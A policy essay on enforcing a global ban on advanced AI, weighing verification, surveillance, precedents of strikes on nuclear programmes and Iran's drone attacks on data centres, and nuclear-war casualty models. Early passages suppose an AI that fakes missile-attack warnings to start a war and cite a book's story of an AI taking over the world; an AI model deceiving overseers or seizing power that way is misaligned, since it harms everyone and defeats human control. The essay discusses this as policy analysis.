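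According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, there is a high risk that deepfakes made with AGI could corrupt the information analysts use. A false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 suggests that an AI could do this without intending to deceive anyone. Russia would deny having a secret cluster whether or not it had one, and it could hardly let inspectors search the whole country.

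Supporters of enforcement have two good replies. An AI clever enough to fool several intelligence services could try to start a war even if there were no moratorium, for example by faking signs of a missile attack, and a successful moratorium would mean fewer such AIs. A nuclear war would also destroy power stations and chip factories, which an AI would need until it had machines to replace human workers.

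Missile launches are easier to check than claims about hidden computers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique of Plan A, notes that radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a nuclear attack, and that each side knows the other has them. Warnings about dangerous AI would depend more on the judgment of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing. Treaty members could reduce the risk of deception by insisting on evidence that is hard to forge digitally, such as chips that inspectors have seen in person. But they couldn't get such inspections in the case that matters most, where the accused country refuses to let inspectors in.

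### Hidden projects, a faster race and pretexts

Threats might also push AI projects into secrecy. Supporters of enforcement can cite an August 2026 interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed Plan A. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

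However, the open projects continue under Plan A. A complete ban would leave none to stay ahead of a secret project, which could take ten years and still be first. The argument also barely covers the case of a nuclear power that owns its chips and has the money to protect them. If that country moved its work into military bunkers, foreign experts would learn less about how dangerous the work was, and the country's generals would gain more control over it.

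Other critics fear that governments would use AI safety as a pretext. In his CNAS report, Stokes treats loss of control as only one of five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China. The others include economic growth, military capabilities and influence over information. A government could want to bomb a rival's data centres for any of those other reasons and claim to be protecting humanity. Global Times warned that governments could label any country's chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat".

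The critique of Plan A describes a similar danger under a treaty. Plan A would let the United States and China each destroy the other's AI computing power, but whichever did so would lose its own. China might do this simply because it expected its economy to suffer less than America's. One of Plan A's authors replied that the arrangement would still be a significant improvement on the present situation, even if governments had to muddle through disputes case by case.

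MIRI's answer is to forbid attackers from pursuing wider aims and to set limits in numbers. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse than a vague right to act against threats, and governments that want a war can usually find an excuse without an AI treaty. But the evidence that someone had broken the limit might be secret, so outsiders would have to trust the attacker. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* who supported Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor still thought a standing agreement to bomb would set a bad precedent. They noted that countries had limited the spread of nuclear weapons, sometimes by force, without a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor.

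### Whether the danger is too speculative

Critics who reject the pause itself first dispute the forecast of catastrophe behind it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticizes them for supporting an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises.

Kraus argues that nobody knows how hard it is to give a superintelligence the right goals, whether one with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, or how the world would change before anyone built it. On the last point, he criticises the book's story about Sable, an AI that takes over the world, because Sable's makers do no real safety testing and its world has no meaningful AI regulations. Since he wrote that, Sanders and Casar have proposed their ban and the leading companies have promised to hire outside auditors. This partly supports his view, since people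 did notice the danger, though nobody has yet made the companies stop. Kraus also warns sceptics not to declare victory, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set a general test for drastic government measures. They count a measure as more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They weren't writing about airstrikes, but bombing a half-built data centre would have the first two features, and would have the third if a president ordered it without consulting the legislature.

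Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient. Laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, and hospitals and power companies could get help finding flaws in their software. They note that automated tools have long been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and that defenders learned to use them, though they admit that attackers had the advantage for a while.

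The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that governments can give some dangers low priority by classing them as "speculative risk". The objection is sound on this point, because a danger can be real before anyone has proved it. Resilience also works best against harms people can recover from. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples involve hackers and terrorists, but stronger hospitals wouldn't necessarily help against an AI that could kill everyone.

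*AI is Not Normal Technology* disagrees with the two men but reports another of their arguments, that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI is an ordinary technology. In that case a moratorium would have delayed useful medicines, and a war to enforce it would have killed people for nothing. Supporters of drastic measures can answer that milder ones might leave everyone dead if AI isn't ordinary. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to require more evidence before bombing a nuclear power than before regulating a company, because a government can't undo a bombing the way it can repeal a regulation.

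### Surveillance

Haldar thinks a ban would need a global police state, with inspectors looking inside every data centre and chips that report suspicious work to the authorities. Since people can also train AI on ordinary processors, he expects enforcers to end up policing all computing, banning encryption and watching for heavy electricity use.

That overstates what a ban would need today. MIRI proposes monitoring only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which leaves out phones and laptops. Daley describes chips that could use cryptography to prove what kind of work they had done without revealing its contents. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

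Still, monitoring a few thousand buildings can reveal a great deal if everyone uses the computers inside them. The critique of Plan A objects that governments could read almost anything people asked an AI. Computers guaranteed not to store users' conversations would be capped at the capacity of 100,000 H100s worldwide, while the cap for computers without that guarantee would be 100 billion. The scenario's author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives. A larger private share would help, but a later government could abolish it, as the author admitted.

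Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is smaller than on the present path. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, argues in *Pause World* that even a treaty between just the United States and China would represent the world's people better than the current race does. It would at least give governments a say in decisions that companies now make. But most of the world's people live in neither country, and people in China don't choose their government in free elections.

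Some critics doubt that surveillance would be enough. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried officials. The Institute concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI and give up on stopping its development. But the episode shows only that restricting one company achieves little, which is also why Yudkowsky wants a rule that covers every company.

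The surveillance objection is likely to grow stronger with time. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undermine a system that relies on controlling a single bottleneck. PauseAI itself expects that people will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on home computers. It suggests that governments consider limiting hardware improvements and banning the publication of some algorithms, using methods like those they use against illegal pornography. If the safety research took 30 years, members would have to monitor ever smaller computers or let the ban lapse.

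## What past strikes on weapons programmes achieved

Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent for bombing data centres, and Soares cites Stuxnet. Both were attacks on nuclear programmes, and there have been enough of those to give some idea of how long an attack delays a programme. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen between 1941 and about 2012, all on countries without nuclear weapons. Attacks on nuclear-armed countries are much rarer, so there is far less evidence about whether bombing a data centre in a country that refuses the ban would start a larger war.

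### Iraq's reactor at Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, bought from France, before it began operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that it had delayed an Iraqi bomb by up to 15 years.

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that Israel's attack on the Osiraq reactor did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Israel thought the reactor could make 8 kilograms a year, enough for a bomb in under eight months. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram a year, which would mean five years. Iraq would also have had to fool the French technicians who worked there every day, because making enough plutonium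 for one bomb meant moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. Reiter thinks France would have noticed and cut off the fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. By one account, the programme then grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. That figure seems to come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi defector whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating, so the true growth is uncertain.

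*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid prompted a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than making plutonium. Reiter reports that in 1979, before the raid, Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon. However, USC Dornsife quotes Braut-Hegghammer's description of the effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized".

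Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. Reiter discusses a defence of the raid by Jeremy Tamsett, who credits Israel with this because the Iraqis turned to enrichment after the raid and could not master it. Reiter answers that they had not worked out how to build a bomb either, and that Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one by 1993 or 1994. If so, the raid looks like a success largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait before then.

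### Syria and Stuxnet

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Chellaney (2025) argues in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that the raid delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without ending them. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, writes in *Seeking the Bomb* that the programme was "ultimately thwarted". Narang's view fits better with what followed, since nobody has shown that Syria built another reactor. But civil war broke out in 2011, and Islamic State later seized the area around the site, so the programme might have failed even without the raid.

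President George W. Bush had refused to bomb al-Kibar because he thought that attacking a country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". When Israel bombed it, few leaders condemned Israel and Syria did not retaliate. Israel didn't publicly admit to the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to do nothing without looking weak. Members of a moratorium would give up that advantage if they published a statement after each strike, as MIRI's treaty requires. Yudkowsky's public warnings are meant to stop the holdout from building the site in the first place.

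The computer virus Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it. It changed their speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Some American officials thought it had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the delay was much shorter and that the virus might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its programme. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout. The virus killed nobody, and Iran did not go to war over it, though American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks.

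### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The June 2025 attack on Iran was much larger. According to PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*, Israel and the United States seriously damaged three sites where Iran made and stored highly enriched uranium, and Israel killed an estimated 14 nuclear scientists. Early intelligence assessments suggested a delay of only a few months, according to *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025), although Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.

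So far, Iran has stopped for longer than that. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had detected no repair work at the damaged sites in the 16 months since June 2025 (The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026)). The early estimates of how quickly Iran could rebuild may still have been right, because Iran may have chosen not to try while the United States was threatening to bomb it again.

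The bombing also left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for. Before the attack, IAEA staff inspected Iranian sites almost daily. They now can't verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026), which PBS reports could be enough for up to ten bombs. The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, 2026). American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon (Arms Control Association, *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*). Iran now has a stronger motive to build one, and outsiders are less likely to notice if it does.

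The delay also didn't bring peace. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second, larger war, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting the bomb. Yet after three months of fighting, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of the nuclear programme (Al-Monitor, 2026). The worst of the fighting ended in April, but in mid-November American aircraft were still striking Iranian missile sites and Iranian drones were still flying at Bahrain (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026).

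### When a strike buys time

Strikes on Iraq and Syria had some success because each country had concentrated its nuclear programme at one site and depended on foreign suppliers, according to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012). France, for example, refused to help Iraq's programme after the Osirak raid. American bombing of Iraq in 1991 achieved less because the United States did not know about some of the sites.

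The effect of a strike also depends on the target's expertise. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country starting out may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have a career interest in doing so, so an attack may persuade it to speed up its programme.

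By that reasoning, bombing would work best against a small country with one large data centre full of imported chips, if the members of a moratorium could stop it from buying more. Bombing would probably delay the United States and China least, because they have other data centres and many experienced engineers. Supporters of enforcement worry most about AI built in these two countries.

### How data centres differ from reactors

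Data centres are easier to damage than many nuclear sites. The United States used its largest non-nuclear bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. A data centre is usually an ordinary industrial building that stops working if it loses power or cooling. Bombing one also would not spread radioactive material.

But a data centre's output is easy to copy. A trained AI model consists of numbers called parameters, and a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. During training, engineers regularly save their progress so that they can restart after a fault. Those files are several times larger, but a company can easily keep copies in another city. If the members bombed the building halfway through training, the engineers might lose only a few hours of work, provided they had other chips to continue on.

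Bombing wrecked Iran's nuclear plants but may have left their most dangerous product intact, 440 kilograms of uranium that is now missing. A copied AI model would be far easier to hide. A country holding out against the ban would still need chips to run the model, though usually far fewer than it took to train. A strike before training finishes would therefore be much more useful than one afterwards.

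Spare capacity could matter more than the damage. Suppose a holdout has five equal clusters and uses one for training and four to serve customers. If the members bomb the training cluster, the government can order another to stop serving customers and take over the training, perhaps within days. To stop the project, the members would have to destroy all five at about the same time, which would look much more like the start of a war.

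If chips are available, a data centre can be rebuilt much faster than a nuclear reactor, which takes years. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI fitted out a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months. But a holdout that had lost its chips and couldn't buy more would have to make its own, and a bombed chip factory could take years to replace. So the estimate that extensive attacks could delay a country's AI by one to five years depends on destroying chips on a large scale.

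### What happened to Amazon's data centres

Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon data centres are the best evidence of what bombing does to such buildings. On 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began, Iranian drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

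Cloud companies divide each region into zones, each with one or more data centres, so that customers can switch to another zone if one fails. This precaution failed in the Emirates because the drones knocked out two of the three zones at once (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

Some customers recovered quickly anyway. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), a software company's incident log, records that its engineers had restored part of the service by the next day, although users couldn't yet change their settings. But MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) reports that customers' databases in Bahrain had stopped working and that nobody could move them elsewhere or restore them from backups.

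The buildings have fared much worse than most of the work done in them. In the spring, Amazon expected repairs to take several months. In mid-September it announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one zone in the Emirates, and was still working on the other two zones there. By then, most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026)). Many customers in Bahrain had moved before a second attack in April, because Amazon had urged them to do so after the first, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

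A few cheap drones put data centres out of action for more than six months, but most of the centres' customers were soon working elsewhere. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, so an AI company would find it harder to move one than a bank would to move its website, though planning for an attack would make it easier. Amazon can also afford replacements. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026 alone.

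The attacks may also make future data centres harder to bomb. The Emirates is planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus with OpenAI and other American companies. It is now considering spreading the buildings across the country, putting some underground and protecting them with missile interceptors, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* (2026). The Emirates may take these precautions before its campus is attacked, whereas Saddam dispersed and hid his nuclear programme after the strike on Osirak.

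### Near-strikes on China

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when they were attacked. A holdout that had them might react very differently, so the closest historical comparisons are attacks that governments considered or carried out against countries that had nuclear weapons or were about to get them.

In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the decade. William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear sites (Burr and Richelson 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). Officials drew up plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Some of the options involved tactical nuclear weapons. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser,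 wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

The Soviet Union refused to help the United States attack China's nuclear programme, and President Lyndon Johnson was facing an election. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had also concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. China tested one on 16 October 1964, and the United States came to accept it.

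Opponents of enforcement can fairly cite this as a case in which frightened officials nearly started a war over something less dangerous than they thought. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that the United States could deter Mao after he had the bomb, but nobody could deter a superintelligence. The case can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that an American government held back from attacking a country that had no nuclear weapons yet, partly because it expected the consequences to be too severe.

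By 1969 China had a few nuclear weapons. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River. Mao meant the ambush to deter a Soviet attack, but the Soviet leaders saw it as aggression and fought back. They then hinted several times that they might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear sites, while offering talks about the border (Gerson 2010, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*).

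China ignored the hints at first. In August the head of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. This convinced China's leaders that the danger was real, and within weeks they agreed to negotiate. Then they began to suspect the talks were a cover for a surprise nuclear attack. In October Mao and other leaders fled Beijing, and China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

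Supporters of Yudkowsky's plan can point out that the Soviet threat in 1969 worked once China believed it. But the Soviet Union was asking China to talk, which is much less than asking it to give up a project it considered vital. The threat also came closer to causing a war once China believed it, because Chinese leaders were so alarmed that they might have mistaken an accident for an attack. Yudkowsky worries about the opposite problem, that holdouts won't take a warning seriously enough.

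### Attacks on countries with nuclear weapons

India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan in the 1980s to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the attack might well have caused a war. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of these facilities every January.

India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, when both had nuclear weapons. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May attacked what it called terrorist camps there. By 10 May each country was striking the other's air bases. One of India's targets, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defence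 minister then denied that one was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. American officials had been pressing them to stop, though India denies that this led to the ceasefire.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. It still had its land-based missiles, its submarines and most of its bombers, so the attack had not threatened that ability.

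An older case resembles a strike on a data centre more closely. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear weapons programme. None landed near it, and Israel, under American pressure, did not retaliate.

None of these attacks led to the use of nuclear weapons. This is somewhat reassuring, but four cases, counting the fighting of 1969, are too few to estimate the risk precisely. If the chance of nuclear war had been 50 percent each time, the chance of avoiding it all four times would have been about 6 percent, so the risk was probably below 50 percent. That figure rises to 41 percent if the risk was 20 percent each time, and to 96 percent if it was 1 percent. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, although the case for a strike might depend on which it is. Even 20 attacks in a row without nuclear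 war would be unsurprising if the risk were 5 percent each time.

Governments are also more likely to attack when they expect the other side to hold back, and they often abandon plans that look too dangerous, as the United States did with China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994. The attacks that took place may therefore have been less risky than the ones governments decided against. Members of a moratorium who had promised to bomb any forbidden data centre would have less freedom to choose when to attack, so their attacks could be riskier than past ones.

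But fear of retaliation doesn't always restrain governments. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that states would accept serious consequences if they thought a rival's bomb threatened their security. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, said afterwards that his government had been prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's programme. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone might well be prepared to risk war too.

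These cases differ from a strike on AI in ways that could make nuclear escalation either less or more likely. Bombing a data centre wouldn't damage the holdout's nuclear weapons, so its leaders would have less reason to fear losing them than Russia's leaders did in June 2025. But they might think the attackers were taking away their best chance of becoming the world's leading power. In May 2025 the United States could press India and Pakistan to stop fighting. If the United States were bombing China, no stronger country could press them both to stop.

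### Acting on wrong intelligence

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Part of their evidence was a purchase of aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, but they were for rockets. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians eventually died in the violence that followed the invasion.

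Analysts had earlier made the opposite mistake and missed a real programme in Iraq. Inspectors who entered the country after the 1991 war were surprised by how much it had hidden, as The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* recounts. Analysts then had reason to worry about missing another programme, and Saddam encouraged their suspicions because he wanted Iran to think he was still dangerous. American intelligence also misjudged China's first bomb in 1964, expecting it to use plutonium rather than uranium.

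A country accused of hiding something has trouble proving that it isn't. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a holdout has a secret data centre, and inspectors would find it 80 percent of the time if it existed. If they search and find nothing, the chance that it exists is still about 17 percent. A second independent search that also found nothing would lower it to about 4 percent. No number of searches would bring it to zero, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

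Daley thinks the decision about how much uncertainty to accept is political. In the 1963 dispute over how many nuclear test inspections to allow, each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could tolerate, not on seismology. Daley warns that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Better analysis of computer records, for example, could expose more cheating but also more of a country's secrets, making that country less willing to hand over the records. If it withheld some, politicians opposed to the agreement could use the remaining doubt to demand still more access.

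A country facing bombing may help its attackers by giving information to inspectors. Military action against Iran followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. It refuses to resume normal inspections while Trump is threatening to bomb it. As the refusal continues, outsiders know less about Iran's uranium, which makes another strike easier to argue for. A holdout with no secret data centre could end up in the same position if it kept inspectors out for fear of being bombed.

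## How many people a nuclear war would kill

If a strike on a data centre led to nuclear war, the number of deaths would depend mainly on how many cities burned. One weapon fired at an empty area might kill hardly anyone. A war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people within days, and famine might kill billions more over the next few years. Scientists disagree about how bad the famine would be, mostly because they disagree about how high the smoke from burning cities would rise.

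### Deaths from the explosions

The two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Many Russian missiles carry warheads of 800 kilotons. NUKEMAP, an online simulator, estimates that one of these could kill up to about 2 million people in New York, so a handful aimed at large cities could kill several million.

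A holdout might start by exploding a single nuclear weapon as a warning. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) includes a scenario in which a country explodes one 20-kiloton weapon outside any city to "demonstrate resolve". Most of the danger would then come from the other side's response.

The report also sketches a regional war with 150 warheads, a US–China war with 400 and a US–Russia war with 2,000. It assumes that each country would use about half its weapons and aim mainly at military targets. In that case, 20 warheads would land in or near cities in the regional war, 180 in the US–China war and 400 in the US–Russia war. The report does not estimate how many people would die.

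### From burning cities to famine

*Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) traces the idea of nuclear winter to the early 1980s, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war would severely damage the environment. Other researchers then worked out that the smoke could cool the whole planet.

The heat from a nuclear explosion can set buildings on fire several kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If there is plenty to burn and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single enormous fire that draws in air from all sides and sends up a column of smoke. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight.

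How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins at roughly 12 kilometres, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight warms the soot, the warm air carries it higher, and winds spread it around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, which becomes colder and drier. Crops ripen too late or die of frost. Countries that normally export grain keep it for themselves, and people starve in places thousands of kilometres from the nearest explosion.

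Scientists observed part of this process after the large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020. Sunlight lifted the smoke high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest nuclear war that modellers usually study would send up 5 million tonnes.

### The estimate of five billion deaths

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues published the best-known estimate of the famine in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, cites their main findings that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion.

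Xia and her colleagues put six different amounts of soot into a climate model. They fed the resulting sunlight, temperature and rainfall into a model of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat), and the changes in the oceans into a model of fisheries. They assumed that harvests of all other crops would fall by the same proportion as those four, that countries would stop trading food, and that people would eat all the stored food in the first year. The figures below also assume that people would eat half the grain that normally goes to livestock. Finally, the researchers assumed that each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest nothing.

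| War | Weapons on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed by explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
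| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last two columns count some of the same people, because Xia's team did not subtract those killed by the explosions before dividing up the food. The largest war also includes attacks on China.

That war would cool the world's cropland by as much as 14.8°C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now during the last Ice Age. By the end of the second year, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. In the third and fourth years, crops would provide about 90 percent fewer calories.

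Some of these model results depend heavily on assumptions about how people would behave. In the smallest war, crops provide only 7 percent fewer calories, which would still be enough to feed everyone if countries shared the food. The deaths in that case result mainly from the assumption that countries stop trading food. Even without a war, stopping all food trade would leave about 5 percent of the people in the model, roughly 350 million, without enough to eat.

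The assumptions about targets matter even more. The figure of 2 billion requires India and Pakistan to hit cities with at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. The National Academies estimate that the two countries had about 330 weapons in total in 2024. They expect a war to involve about 150 of these, of around 20 kilotons each, used mostly away from cities. That looks closer to the smallest war in Xia's study, or even smaller.

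For a war between the United States and Russia, Xia's team assumed 11 times as many warheads on urban targets as the National Academies committee did. The committee expected 400 warheads to land in or near cities, which is closer to Xia's case of 500 weapons, where 2.5 billion people are left without food. Its American–Chinese war, with 180 mostly larger warheads in or near cities, is closest to Xia's cases of 250 weapons, where 0.9 to 2.1 billion are left without food. These comparisons are very rough, since cities differ in size and in how well they burn, and the committee warned that a real war could involve more than twice as many warheads as its scenarios. But the comparisons suggest 5 billion is close to a worst case.

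### How high the soot would rise

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached a much milder conclusion in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres. The cooling was slight and mostly limited to the far north.

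Reisner's team also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the air between 9 and 13 kilometres up, and got results similar to those of earlier studies. So the two groups largely agree about what soot does at that height, but disagree about how much of it gets there.

The effect on the climate depends partly on how much fuel there is to burn. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found no global effect if the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. If they burned 16 grams and resembled the great city fires of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and affected the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. Nobody knows where modern cities fall in this range. Existing estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible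 to nuclear winter being guaranteed, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a contribution to a United Nations study.

Weather also affects how high the smoke rises. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) explains that wind speed helps determine whether a fire becomes a firestorm or a moving front, and that firestorms send smoke much higher. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not. Moist air also lifts smoke, because water vapour gives off heat when it condenses. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that this effect could carry smoke into the stratosphere, and criticised the Los Alamos simulations for leaving it out. The omission is a serious problem for the Los Alamos result, which is the most reassuring one, but only if firestorms form.

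Xia's side of the argument also has a weakness, because a small group of researchers produced most of the work, often from the same climate simulations. In 2026, researchers provided some independent support by using a British climate model to simulate a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year and the effects lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. This makes the cooling more believable if the soot rises, but does little to show whether the soot would rise.

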